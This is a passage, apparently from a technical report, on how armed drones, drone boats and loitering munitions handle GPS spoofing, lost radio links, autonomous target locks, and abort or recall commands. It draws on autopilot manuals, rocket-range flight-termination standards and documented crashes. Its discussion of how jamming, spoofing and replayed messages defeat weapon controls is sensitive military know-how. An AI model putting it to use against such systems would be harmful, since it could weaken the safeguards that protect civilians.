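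**Matching camera images to maps.** The drone compares the ground below with stored pictures, much as Storm Shadow recognises its target. Each match gives a new position without any radio signal and removes the accumulated drift. With the cheaper accelerometer, a drone flying at 50 metres per second would need an accurate match about every four kilometres to keep its position error within 30 metres.

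That is realistic over towns and roads in clear weather. Over open water there is nothing to match, and fog, snow or darkness can hide landmarks elsewhere. War also changes the landscape, so last month's pictures may show buildings and bridges that no longer exist. The software can also make a wrong match, for instance by confusing two similar villages, and may report it with high confidence.

These defences have different weaknesses, so they work better in combination. A camera can correct inertial drift over land, and a good inertial system can take over for a short stretch of sea. Testifying to Congress in *Taking It to the House*, Humphreys (2012) warned that even the most effective defences against spoofing are not foolproof, but argued that affordable ones would make spoofing much harder. That may be enough for a civilian drone, but a weapon faces opponents with large budgets and a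 strong reason to keep trying.

### When the position sources disagree

Suppose satellite navigation places a drone five kilometres inside its fence, while the inertial system, last corrected ten minutes ago, places it 500 metres outside. The inertial position could be wrong by up to 1.8 kilometres, so the drone could be anywhere from 2.3 kilometres outside to 1.3 kilometres inside. The satellite reading is well beyond that range, so either a sensor is faulty or the satellite signal is false. Averaging the two positions gives a point 2.25 kilometres inside, which matches neither sensor. A majority vote among three sensors would select the false position if two of them were satellite receivers following the same forged signal.

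In the 2020 tests, NASA chose the strictest response and set Safeguard to cut the power if either of its two GPS sources failed or if they differed too much, as Geuther and colleagues explain. This is a good rule over a small test area with clear surroundings. But an armed drone that cuts its power at an unknown position falls on whatever is below, and anyone with a jammer could bring down a whole fleet. The rule also doesn't detect spoofing that affects both sources equally. NASA designed Safeguard to accept a separate system of ground transmitters for places with poor satellite reception, but an attacking force can't count on having those behind enemy lines.

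It makes more sense to decide separately about attacking and flying. The drone should attack only if the target would be inside the fence from every position its sensors have not ruled out. In the example above, that would forbid almost any attack. In the middle of a fenced area 40 kilometres across at sea, two kilometres of uncertainty would make no difference, and the drone could continue. The rule is therefore stricter when the fence is close to something it protects.

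The military objection to stopping an attack whenever the weapon is unsure of its position is that this gives the enemy an easy way to defend itself. Jamming around a radar site near a town would stop the attack for as long as the uncertainty lasted, even if the radar were a lawful target well inside the geofence. Only better inertial sensors or cameras would ease this instance of the always/never dilemma without allowing more attacks in the wrong place.

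The drone also has to fly somewhere in the meantime. It should not navigate home using the signal it has just rejected, since the Iranian engineer said the Sentinel was captured that way. It could instead fly a compass heading away from the nearest protected area while searching for landmarks or a reliable signal. If it finds neither, it could fly to a chosen crash site while its inertial position is still accurate enough to get there.

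A time limit keeps working even when the drone is lost, as long as the timer runs on the drone's own clock. Satellite signals also carry the time, so if a drone sets its clock by them, a spoofer could turn the clock back to the start of its two-hour search. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by less than a second over the Harpy's nine hours, so there is little reason for the timer to depend on satellites.

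## What uncrewed vehicles do when they lose contact

An army that jams satellite navigation usually jams radio links as well, so a drone may lose track of its position and lose contact with its operators within the same minute. Most uncrewed aircraft are then supposed to fly home, but some have crashed, vanished or flown the wrong way. Both sides in the war in Ukraine now use drones that continue to the target after losing contact.

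A radio link consists of an uplink, which carries commands to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries its status back. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to American air traffic controllers, counts the loss of either as lost link. If an armed drone loses only the downlink, its operators can't see what it is about to hit, but they can still order it to stop. If it loses the uplink, they can't prevent the attack, though they may still be able to watch it.

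### From missed signal to final action

The manual for a widely used free autopilot, ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*, describes a typical sequence for a winged aircraft:

1. The autopilot notices that commands from the pilot's radio have stopped or become corrupted, and a timer starts.
2. When a short timeout expires, the aircraft by default begins to circle. Its antenna points in a new direction as it turns, which may bring the signal back.
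3. If the signal returns at this stage, the aircraft resumes what it was doing.
4. If the signal stays away past a second, longer timeout, the aircraft by default flies back to its launch point. Its owner can choose a glide, a parachute or a prepared route instead, or let an aircraft on a programmed mission continue.
5. If the signal returns after that, the aircraft keeps flying home until the pilot switches it to another mode.

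Resuming automatically, as in step 3, is convenient for a survey drone. But an armed drone that did so could resume an attack its operators had already abandoned, so it would be safer to make it wait for a new order.

PX4, another free autopilot, normally makes the vehicle hold its position first, to give the pilot time to intervene. Its *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks the possible responses from least to most severe: warning, holding, returning, landing, stopping the motors and ending the flight. If two faults call for different responses, PX4 takes the more severe one, which suits a small drone over a field better than an armed drone over a town.

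The length of the timeout is a compromise between ignoring brief dropouts and reacting quickly to lasting ones. PX4's manual recommends keeping the first timeout short, because until it expires the aircraft flies on as if the pilot were still holding the sticks in their last position. Suppose a drone's link drops out 20 times in a flight, for five seconds on average, and the lengths of the dropouts follow an exponential distribution. With a ten-second timeout, about 14 per cent of the dropouts would trigger a response, or nearly three per flight. A 30-second timeout would reduce that to about one response in every 20 flights, but a drone flying at 50 metres per second would cover 1.5 kilometres before it reacted. An enemy can also leave a jammer on for longer than any practical timeout.

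A lost-link plan may need information that the drone no longer has. A drone running PX4 can fly home only if it has valid positions for itself and its base. If either is missing, it tries to land. With no usable position at all, a winged aircraft circles at a fixed bank angle for a set time and then descends. A jammer that blocks both the link and satellite navigation can therefore make a drone descend near the jammer instead of returning home.

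Safety responses can also interfere with each other. ArduPilot's manual describes a drone with a low battery that is landing when it drops out of radio range. If its owner has set the receiver to send preset commands after losing the signal, the autopilot treats them as real ones. These commands can cancel the landing, and the drone then flies on until it crashes. The manual also warns that the failsafe will not detect a failure of the autopilot's hardware or software.

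### The final action depends on the vehicle

A plan for a lost link needs an ending as well as a route. The FAA notice lists orbit points, altitudes and preplanned points for ending the flight if recovery is not feasible. The best ending varies with the type of vehicle:

| Vehicle | Continue | Circle or wait | Return | Land, ditch or surface | Self-destruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed scout | Low risk in empty airspace | Good at first, but uses fuel | Usually best | May give the drone to the enemy | Rarely worth the debris |
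| Armed reusable aircraft | Risks an attack nobody can stop | Good at first, but uses fuel | Usually best, with weapons locked | Leaves weapons in the wreck | Protects secrets but drops debris |
| One-way attack drone | Completes the attack, wanted or not | Makes it an easy target | Often out of range | Leaves a live warhead | Removes the warhead but drops debris |
| Boat | Risks collisions | Holds position while fuel lasts | Works if the route is clear | Stopping is easy, but the boat drifts | Dangerous near ships and harbours |
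| Underwater vehicle | Normal, because contact is rare | Drains the battery out of sight | Works if navigation is accurate | Restores radio contact but reveals the vehicle | Dangerous near ships and divers |

Even for unarmed aircraft, protecting the vehicle and protecting other people can require different plans. ArduPilot's developers wrote a second set of failsafe options for the Outback Challenge, a drone competition. ArduPilot's *Advanced Failsafe Configuration* explains that the normal failsafe is designed to save the aircraft, while the competition rules are meant to keep flights safe within a defined region of airspace. Under those rules, it can be right to crash an aircraft deliberately before it leaves the region.

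A boat can stop its engine without sinking, which makes the immediate response easier. L3Harris' *ASView Control System* advertises an emergency stop and a setting that disengages propulsion as a last response. But a stopped boat is still an obstacle. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *New Workboat Code Includes Remotely Operated Unmanned Vessels for First Time*, Britain's workboat code requires a remotely operated vessel in this state to give "not under command" signals, which warn other crews that it might not give way. A navy would be reluctant to have an attack boat draw attention to itself with these signals near an enemy coast.

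The Society of Maritime Industries' *MASS UK Industry Conduct Principles and Code of Practice* treats loss of contact as an emergency once it has lasted for a "critical time period", at which point the operator must inform the authorities. The period depends on the vessel's last confirmed location, its risk level and its cargo, so a vessel carrying explosives near a shipping lane should have a short one.

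Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an untethered underwater vehicle is out of contact most of the time. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* gives small underwater vehicles a default timeout of five seconds, which suits one controlled through a cable. An untethered vehicle needs a timetable instead. If it fails to surface and report at an agreed time, its operators know that something is wrong, and if it surfaces but receives no signal, it can follow its contingency plan.

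### When the contingency plan is the danger

A lost-link plan may be hours old when the vehicle needs it. By then, the base may have closed or come under attack, and friendly aircraft may have moved into the return route. Operators can update the plan only while the link works, so the vehicle will follow the last version it received.

Weather can make a return plan that was sound at take-off fail. Suppose a drone with 40 minutes of battery left loses contact 60 kilometres from its base. At 100 kilometres per hour in still air, it gets home in 36 minutes. Against a headwind of 20 kilometres per hour, it would need 45 minutes, so its battery runs out nearly seven kilometres short. PX4 can start the return earlier, when the remaining flight time falls to the time needed to get back. But with an ordinary battery, this function never triggers or gives a warning unless the owner has entered the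 battery's capacity.

Over populated areas, pilots of other aircraft also need to know where the drone will go. *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, notes that manufacturers and operators use different procedures, which makes the aircraft less predictable for controllers. An American aviation official named Davis told Air & Space Forces Magazine that some drones climbed to 4,000 feet to regain contact while others made hard turns or loops. He said that was acceptable on a battlefield but not "in the middle of Cleveland". Some aircraft automatically transmit the code 7400 to show controllers that they have lost their link, but the operators of an armed drone would not want it to identify itself over enemy territory.

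In war, predictable lost-link behaviour can also help the enemy. If drones of one type always fly straight back to their launch point, an enemy can jam one and follow it to its crew, or place a gun under the usual return route. The Iranian engineer's disputed account of the Sentinel's capture also began with jamming that forced the drone onto autopilot. Crews can vary the route and send the drone to a decoy landing site, but this makes it harder for friendly gunners to recognise a returning drone.

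### Aircraft that did not come home

On 2 August 2010, US Navy operators at Patuxent River in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a 1.4-tonne uncrewed helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight. Its program should have brought it back to base, but FlightGlobal reports that it veered northwest. It flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* puts it about 40 miles from the city.

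The operators regained control by switching to another ground station. The Navy found a software anomaly and restricted further flights. The Register's *Robot kill-chopper goes rogue above Washington DC!* (2010) cites reports that a user's action contributed. A Navy officer quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* confirmed that the automatic return "did not happen as planned". Normal use would have barely tested this software, as with the backup in the M85 bomblet.

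A year earlier, on 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. The Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* describes how the drone stayed on a course out of the country until a crewed aircraft brought it down in a remote area. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds details from leaked Pentagon documents. The Reaper was armed and heading for Tajikistan when an F-15E fighter hit its engine with a missile. The drone's controller, who had regained control at the last minute, steered it into a mountainside. The Air Force received no reports of civilian injuries. Neither account explains why the Reaper did not turn back by itself.

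Russia appears to have shot down one of its own drones on 5 October 2024. The S-70 Okhotnik, a combat aircraft weighing more than 20 tonnes, fell near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. A local Ukrainian official first announced that Ukrainian forces had downed a Russian fighter, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces shoot down Russian fighter jet in Donetsk region*. Video later suggested that a Russian Su-57 fighter had shot down the drone.

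The cause is still uncertain. Analysts cited in BBC News' *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* thought Russia had lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and had destroyed it to stop Ukraine from capturing it. Janes reported that unnamed Russian officials had told Russian news channels that the drone malfunctioned on a test flight and its escort shot it down for safety. The S-70 fell in territory that Ukrainian forces controlled, so destroying it did not keep the wreck from Ukraine. Debris damaged several houses but hurt nobody. ABC News' *Ukraine downs a Russian warplane and Russia claims gains in the east* describes photographs of the charred wreck on a house that had caught fire.

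Both shoot-downs depended on a crewed fighter reaching the drone in time. A force that launches hundreds of small drones at once could not give each one an escort.

American accident reports also describe three Predators, an older type of armed drone, that never got home:

- In April 2009 one carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact over Afghanistan and crashed. The U.S. Air Force (2009) found the wreck the next day, downwind of its last reported position.
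- In June 2015 a fuel leak caught fire in another Predator's engine compartment. The fire damaged the data link, the electrical system and the flight controls, so the cause of the lost link also prevented the drone from flying its lost-link route, as the U.S. Air Force investigation concluded.
- In September 2017 a new crew lost contact with a Predator about a minute after taking over. It should have flown an emergency route that its pilot had entered, but neither radar operators nor a nearby fighter could find it with certainty. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* could not explain the lost link, and searchers had not found the wreck when the investigation ended almost a year later.

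The best public figures for the whole American fleet are old. The Washington Post spent a year reviewing official accident records and counted more than 400 large military drones that had crashed since 2001, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014). AFP's *More than 400 US military drones lost in crashes* (2014) puts the exact count at 418 by the end of 2013, 194 of them in Class A, the most serious category. Gizmodo's *Our Drones Are Crashing at an Alarming Rate* reported that links had failed or been disrupted in more than a quarter of the worst crashes, which is at least 49 if the worst crashes were the 194 in Class A.

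These figures show that lost links mattered, but they don't measure how often a drone that loses its link fails to return, because they don't count the lost links that ended in an uneventful landing. Lost contact was also not necessarily the cause in all 49 cases, since a link can fail because the aircraft is already breaking up, as the 2015 fire shows.

### Boats that bolt and boats that drift

Two accidents with US Navy drone boats off California in 2025 could be mistaken for lost-link failures. In one, on 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of the Channel Islands Harbor when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that a Navy spokesperson blamed an "inadvertent command" for starting the engine.

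Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives a fuller account, which Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces. An operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomous mode. That mode required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied by rope to the towboat. The boat sped off, weaved from side to side and overturned the towboat, then turned back towards the captain in the water. Another captain put his vessel in the way, and a third boat picked up the man, who was not seriously injured. The link had worked, since it delivered the mistaken message, but the captain had no way to take control of the boat behind him. The developers later added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

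In July one drone boat stalled during a test, and another hit its side at speed and vaulted over the deck. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that this collision and the June accident both came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. A lost-link timer that monitors only the operator's radio would not detect such a communication breakdown. The boats in the July collision, and reportedly in the June accident, were BlackSea's. A BlackSea boat also became inoperable during a test in the Middle East in early 2026, a source told Al-Monitor (2026).

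Ukraine's explosive drone boats are better examples of lost contact at sea. On 5 June 2026, one exploded near an oil terminal in the Romanian port of Constanța. The Romanian Defence Ministry said it detonated by itself and hurt nobody (McGrath and Ghirda, 2026, *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion*). The authorities evacuated part of the area and sent ships and helicopters to search it (The Public, *The Ukrainian Navy has explained the appearance of a maritime drone*). Ukraine's navy blamed Russian electronic warfare for the loss of control and said it had passed information to Romania to prevent casualties (Ukrinform, *Ukraine confirms naval drone reached Romania due to enemy EWs measures*). If a self-destruct device caused the explosion, it should have acted in open water, before the boat reached a port.

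Boats can also travel a long way after their mission has failed. Fishermen found a Ukrainian Magura, still full of explosives, off the Turkish coast about 900 miles from Ukrainian-held territory, according to The War Zone's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey*. Turkish specialists judged it too risky to move and blew it up at sea. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Lost Magura Drone Destroyed in Turkey* includes the regional governor's explanation and mentions a drone built on a jet ski that washed ashore in 2024. *Ukraine war situation update* (2026), from the conflict-tracking group ACLED, describes drifting drones as a new danger to Black Sea shipping, in addition to mines.

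An explosive boat adrift poses much the same danger as an unanchored mine, so a timer like the Hague rule's one-hour limit for those mines would suit it. In a crowded sea, it would usually be better for the boat to neutralize itself than to explode.

### Locking on before the signal goes

A one-way attack drone is most likely to lose its link just before it hits. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone descends, and defenders put their jammers next to what they want to protect. If the drone turned back or landed every time it lost contact, many attacks would fail in the last few seconds. Ukraine and Russia have responded by letting software fly the final approach.

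With a typical target lock, the operator marks a vehicle in the drone's video. The software stores the vehicle's appearance, finds the best match in each new frame and steers the drone towards it. If the link then fails, the attack continues. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 loitering munition could pursue a selected target in this way after losing the data connection, although Just Security notes that operators still flew most of the mission.

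The closer a drone is to its target when it locks on, the less time there is for the situation to change before it hits. At 30 metres per second, a drone that locks on from 600 metres away hits after 20 seconds. From three kilometres away it takes 100 seconds. An ambulance could arrive in that time, or soldiers beside the target vehicle could surrender, and nobody could call off the attack if the link had failed.

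The tracker can also lose its target. If the tank drives behind a smoke screen and a similar-looking lorry comes out, the software may switch to the lorry, which the operator never chose. Designers can reduce this risk by making the drone break off the attack when the match becomes poor, but then the enemy can stop attacks with smoke.

Fibre-optic control lets a person stay in charge of a drone until impact, even under radio jamming. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries video and commands as light. Both armies use such drones. But the spool adds weight and limits the range, and the fibre can lead enemy soldiers back towards the crew. The fibre can also snag on a tree or break, so the drone still needs a lost-link plan.

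### Who chose the target?

In June 2025, Ukraine used quadcopters to attack airfields deep inside Russia in Operation Spiderweb. Just Security describes operators choosing the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could correct their flight path after losing the signal, use computer vision to identify and prioritize targets, and detonate on impact. Most public information about the control system comes from Ukraine, and it does not show how many drones lost their signal or what those drones did next.

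The operation probably counts as semi-autonomous under the American definition if each operator picked a particular group of parked aircraft and the drone only chose among them. Continuing after losing contact was also less risky at a military airfield than elsewhere, because parked bombers do not move and few civilian objects there look like them.

Russia's V2U seems to go further. Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition and dates its deployment to February 2025. According to Just Security, it can operate where jamming prevents radio control, and it reportedly uses AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. This description depends on Ukrainian intelligence, which can examine wrecks but also has an interest in emphasising the threat. Even if the software can select targets, Russian crews may not always use that function.

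An earlier dispute shows how difficult this is to determine from outside. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes. An attack without a data connection is consistent with both accounts, because a drone can continue to a target that a person chose before the link failed.

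A more useful test is what the weapon does if the chosen target disappears. If it breaks off, the operator's choice still limits the attack, but if it searches for another target, it is selecting targets itself, even if only after losing contact. The US directive makes a similar distinction for semi-autonomous weapons, which must not select new targets when communications fail.

An army can also require an operator to approve each attack. The Altius drone, made by the American defence company Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether it attacked. Under this rule, a drone that loses contact before the operator decides must not attack, but it may still complete an attack the operator has already approved.

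A truce announced during a 20-second dive would probably come too late even if the link worked. A V2U that works as Ukrainian intelligence describes could search for targets until its battery ran out, and jamming would prevent its crew from telling it to stop.

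## How abort, recall and command-destruct links work under attack

A radio order can stop a weapon only if it arrives in time and the weapon accepts it as genuine. An enemy can attack the link by blocking real orders or sending false ones.

### From decision to effect

Suppose a loitering munition is diving on a radar when a bus pulls up beside the antenna. A full abort takes seven steps:

1. The operator sees the bus, decides to abort and, if the rules require it, gets a commander's approval.
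2. The control station encodes the order as a short message that names the weapon and carries proof of its origin.
3. A transmitter sends the message, perhaps through a satellite.
4. The weapon's receiver picks the signal out of the noise and corrects any errors.
5. The weapon checks that the message is genuine and new.
6. The weapon pulls out of its dive or disables its warhead.
7. The weapon sends back an acknowledgement.

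The last useful moment is the latest time at which the bus can appear and still be saved. It equals the time of impact minus all the delays before the abort takes effect:

*T*(last) = *T*(impact) − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ).

The acknowledgement does not count, because the attack has already ended by then. The delay in the video does count, since the operator cannot react to a bus that is not yet on the screen. With invented but plausible figures, the delays add up like this:

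| Delay | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 0.5 |
| Operator recognises the bus and decides | 3.0 |
| Commander approves | 4.0 |
| Control station encodes and sends the order | 0.2 |
| Signal travels through a satellite | 0.3 |
| Weapon decodes and checks the order | 0.2 |
| Weapon pulls out of the dive | 3.0 |
| Total | 11.2 |

In a 20-second dive, the abort process must begin within the first 8.8 seconds to succeed. At 50 metres per second, the drone is still 560 metres from the radar when that limit expires. A link with no delay would extend the limit by only 1.2 seconds, while letting the operator abort without approval would extend it by four. Disabling the warhead instead of pulling out of the dive would add nearly three more, but the drone would still crash beside the bus.

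The operator should repeat the order without waiting for an acknowledgement. If each copy has a 70 per cent chance of getting through and losses are independent, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one of five copies sent within a second will arrive. Losses under jamming are unlikely to be independent, because a jammer would probably block all five copies.

### How rocket ranges do it

American missile and rocket ranges have detailed public rules for stopping a vehicle by radio. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) covers systems that end a vehicle's flight before it can endanger people. Range safety staff, not the team flying the vehicle, control these systems.

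The vehicle carries dedicated receivers, which must get an "arm" order before they will accept "terminate". Older receivers use a combination of tones for each order. Tones A and C together arm the system, and it terminates the flight when B replaces C while A continues. This two-step sequence makes it unlikely that noise will destroy a rocket, but it does not stop a saboteur who knows the tones and has a strong enough transmitter.

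No single failure may disable a command-destruct system or create an unacceptable risk by setting it off. The standard solution is two separate chains of components, each with its own power source, which must be independent of the vehicle's other systems. The two chains may still share some parts. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* lists two antennas, two receivers and two detonators on each Space Shuttle booster, but only one safe-and-arm device, which keeps the charges from firing before they should.

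Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the start of the command and the termination. A missile flying at two kilometres per second covers 500 metres in that time. The council warns that the safety officer's reaction time and delays in tracking and displays add to this delay. Human decisions similarly take up most of the 11.2 seconds in the example.

The standard requires a reliability of at least 99.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Proving that by trial alone would take about 3,000 terminations without a failure. The council usually treats the requirement as met if the system follows the council's design and testing rules, so the figure is not a failure rate measured in flight. American licensing rules for commercial launches recognise a "reduced reliability" class of flight safety system (Federal Register, 2025).

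Some vehicles also have a fail-safe that ends the flight if the command signal is lost for longer than a set time, which is the simplest form of renewed permission. To avoid losing a vehicle because one receiver has failed, engineers can connect two receivers so that the fail-safe acts only when both have lost the signal. The owner has to accept the risk that the fail-safe will destroy a healthy vehicle.

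A range can accept that risk more easily than an army, because it can usually keep other transmitters off its frequencies. Its receivers must reject an interfering signal that has less than 80 per cent of the real signal's power, but a jammer can be stronger than that. Because received power falls with the square of the distance, a 10-watt jammer one kilometre from a weapon delivers ten times as much power to the receiver as a 10-kilowatt command transmitter 100 kilometres away, if the antennas are alike.

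Newer autonomous systems use at least two independent tracking sources to compare the vehicle's flight with limits loaded before launch, and end the flight from on board if it exceeds them. SpaceX first used one on a Falcon 9 launch on 19 February 2017, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System* (2017). Replacing command destruct with an autonomous system also cuts the number of range systems involved in a launch from about 16 to about five, a Space Force general estimated in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*.

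The council still requires approval for each mission, vehicle and range before an autonomous system may replace radio command. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) says the agency must add its own requirements when a rocket carries people.

An autonomous system has no command link for an enemy to jam, but false position data can defeat it, as they can a geofence. It also enforces only the limits loaded before launch. A rocket range rarely needs more, because the places it has to protect do not change in mid-flight, but such a system would not respond to a ceasefire declared after launch.

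### Two ways to stop, and how each fails

A weapon built for stop-on-command treats silence as consent, and one built for renewed permission treats silence as a reason to stop. The same interference can therefore have opposite effects on them:

| Event | Stop-on-command | Renewed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy jams the link | Attack continues | Weapon stops when its permission runs out |
| Enemy forges a stop order | Weapon abandons an attack its commanders want | Same, if the weapon also accepts stop orders |
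| Enemy forges a permission | No effect | Weapon continues after its commanders stop renewing |
| Enemy replays an old message | Old stop order may end a new attack | Old renewal may extend the permission |
| Weapon's receiver fails | Attack continues | Weapon stops when its permission runs out |
| Command post loses power | Attack continues | Weapon stops when its permission runs out |
| Weapon's clock stops | No effect on stop orders | Permission may never run out |

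Jamming is the most likely of these attacks against renewed permission, since it takes no secret knowledge and protects the jammer's own side. Defenders would seldom want to forge a permission, because doing so would keep the weapon attacking them. But someone who wanted to wreck a truce might forge one, as might an enemy who had already diverted the weapon towards a neutral country.

A weapon can use both methods. A stop order then works within seconds if the link is open, and the permission expires later if it is not. Combining them protects better against unwanted attacks than either method alone, but it also gives the enemy two ways to stop an attack the operator wants.

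### What protects the link

The control station authenticates each message by combining it with a secret key to calculate a short tag. The weapon has the same key, repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a 64-bit tag, a random guess has about one chance in 18 billion billion of being right. *Flight Termination Command Authentication Using Block Encryption* (2002) describes how to authenticate commands on a one-way link, where the vehicle cannot request further proof.

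Newer range equipment uses related methods. In a NASA diagram, the safety officer's order passes through an encoder and an encryption unit before it reaches the transmitter. In *Missile Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Flight Safety System*, L3Harris advertises a receiver that corrects errors in the message and decrypts it on board.

As with satellite signals, an enemy can record a genuine message and send it again later. The usual defence is to put a counter or the time in every message and have the weapon reject any message older than the last one it accepted. MAVLink 2, a protocol for drone links, uses a timestamp that only increases, according to Lumistar's *Secure UAV Telemetry Systems*.

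A drone that rejects repeated messages can still accept one that an enemy has delayed. Suppose an enemy jams the drone's receiver at 14:00 while recording the renewal message elsewhere, then sends the recording at 14:09. The drone has not received the message before, so it treats it as new. If the message reads "continue for ten minutes", the permission now lasts until 14:19, whereas "continue until 14:10" would give the enemy no extra time. A permission should therefore state when it ends, and the drone needs a clock that an enemy cannot reset.

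In **frequency hopping**, the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels in a secret order. A jammer without that order has to spread its power across the channels. With 100 channels, each gets a hundredth of the power, which cuts the jammer's range by a factor of ten. The jammer could instead block ten channels completely, but error correction and repetition can make up for losing a tenth of the signal. Hopping works less well against a jammer that detects each jump and follows it quickly, and it may fail against one very close to the weapon.

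Directional antennas concentrate the signal towards the intended receiver and pick up less from other directions. They also make the link harder for an enemy to detect. However, the weapon has to compute where to point its antenna, and its own body may block the signal during a dive. A jammer between the weapon and its relay is in the direction where the antenna is most sensitive.

Several relays give an order several routes to the weapon. If three relays each work 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least one works 99.9 per cent of the time. But if a jammer near the target overwhelms the weapon's own receiver on one mission in 20, all three routes fail together on those missions, and the overall chance of an order getting through falls to about 95 per cent. Adding more relays would barely improve that figure. Relays should also pass on messages without holding the keys, so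 that an enemy who takes over a relay can block orders but not forge them.

### The two generals

An unreliable link limits what the two ends can know about each other, even when no enemy is forging messages. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) sets out the standard illustration, which the computer scientist Jim Gray introduced in 1978. Two generals are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

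General A sends General B a message proposing an attack at dawn. A will not attack without knowing that the message arrived, so B sends a confirmation. B will not attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on.

No scheme avoids this. Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the one that needs the fewest deliveries. It needs at least one, because without any messages B would not know about the plan. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver must attack even if it did not arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the exchange with the fewest deliveries. *Common knowledge revisited* states that under any correct protocol, neither general ever attacks.

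Randomness can slightly reduce the risk that two sides disagree about whether to attack. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) studies a method with a fixed number of message rounds, *R*. One side picks a secret random number from 1 to *R* and sends it with its first message. Each side counts its levels of confirmation ("I know", "I know that you know", and so on) and attacks only if the count reaches the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so the sides disagree only if the secret number equals the higher count.

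An enemy who cannot read the messages doesn't know where to create that gap, so succeeds with a probability of at most 1/*R*. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum prove that no method can guarantee a lower risk against such an enemy. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent therefore takes 100 rounds, far too many for a 20-second dive.

A recall can still work, because the drone can stop as soon as it receives the order, whether or not its commanders know that it has. If its acknowledgement reaches them, they know. If they hear nothing, they cannot tell whether the drone stopped and its acknowledgement was lost, or whether it never received the order.

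Suppose the commanders want to send a convoy through the drone's search area. They can make this safe by moving the convoy only after an acknowledgement arrives. But if the acknowledgement never arrives, the convoy may wait for hours even though the drone stopped long ago.

### Permissions that expire

In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) addressed a similar problem with shared files. They proposed giving each computer a lease, which is the right to use its stored copy of a file for a limited time, such as ten seconds. Before changing the file, the server must get approval from every computer with a current lease. If it cannot reach one of them, it waits until that computer's lease runs out and then makes the change safely.

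A lease is a permission to attack that expires unless commanders renew it. Suppose they renew a drone's permission every two minutes, and each renewal lasts ten minutes. They send one at 14:02, learn of a ceasefire at 14:03 and order the drone to stop, but the enemy is jamming the link. The permission runs out at 14:12. Allowing one second for clock error and 20 seconds for a dive already begun, they know the drone will have stopped attacking by 14:12:21. Without an expiring permission, the Harpy-type drone in the ceasefire case could still attack for another six hours.

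The generals' problem remains, since for nine minutes the commanders still don't know what the drone is doing. The lease only limits how long that can last. Halpern and Moses similarly show that weaker forms of coordination, such as acting within a fixed time of each other, are often possible when certainty is not.

The length of the lease raises the always/never dilemma again. A ten-minute permission with renewals every two minutes survives any single dropout of less than six minutes. If each renewal independently has a 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all four renewals due before the permission expires will fail is about 0.8 per cent. A three-minute permission would stop a recalled drone much sooner, but it would lapse if a single renewal failed.

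Delay and clock error eat into a lease. Gray and Cheriton subtract both from its term to find how long the holder can really use it:

usable time = term − message delay − allowance for clock error.

If a permission takes longer to arrive than it lasts, it expires before the weapon receives it. An underwater vehicle that surfaces every six hours therefore needs a permission that lasts more than six hours, and its commanders have to accept waiting that long for it to expire if they lose contact.

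Leases also help if the command post fails. A server that crashes may lose its record of the leases it granted, but Gray and Cheriton note that it can wait out the longest term it gave. A new command post without the old one's records could do the same before declaring an area safe.

All of this depends on the drone obeying its own clock, so the timer has to keep working even if the main software crashes.

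### Recalling 100 weapons

A recall that works well for one weapon may work badly for many. If each of 100 weapons independently obeys with a probability of 0.98, the chance that all of them obey is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

On average, two of the 100 weapons fail to stop, and at least one fails in about seven out of eight recalls. For a 99 per cent chance that all 100 stop, each weapon would have to fail less than about once in 10,000 recalls.

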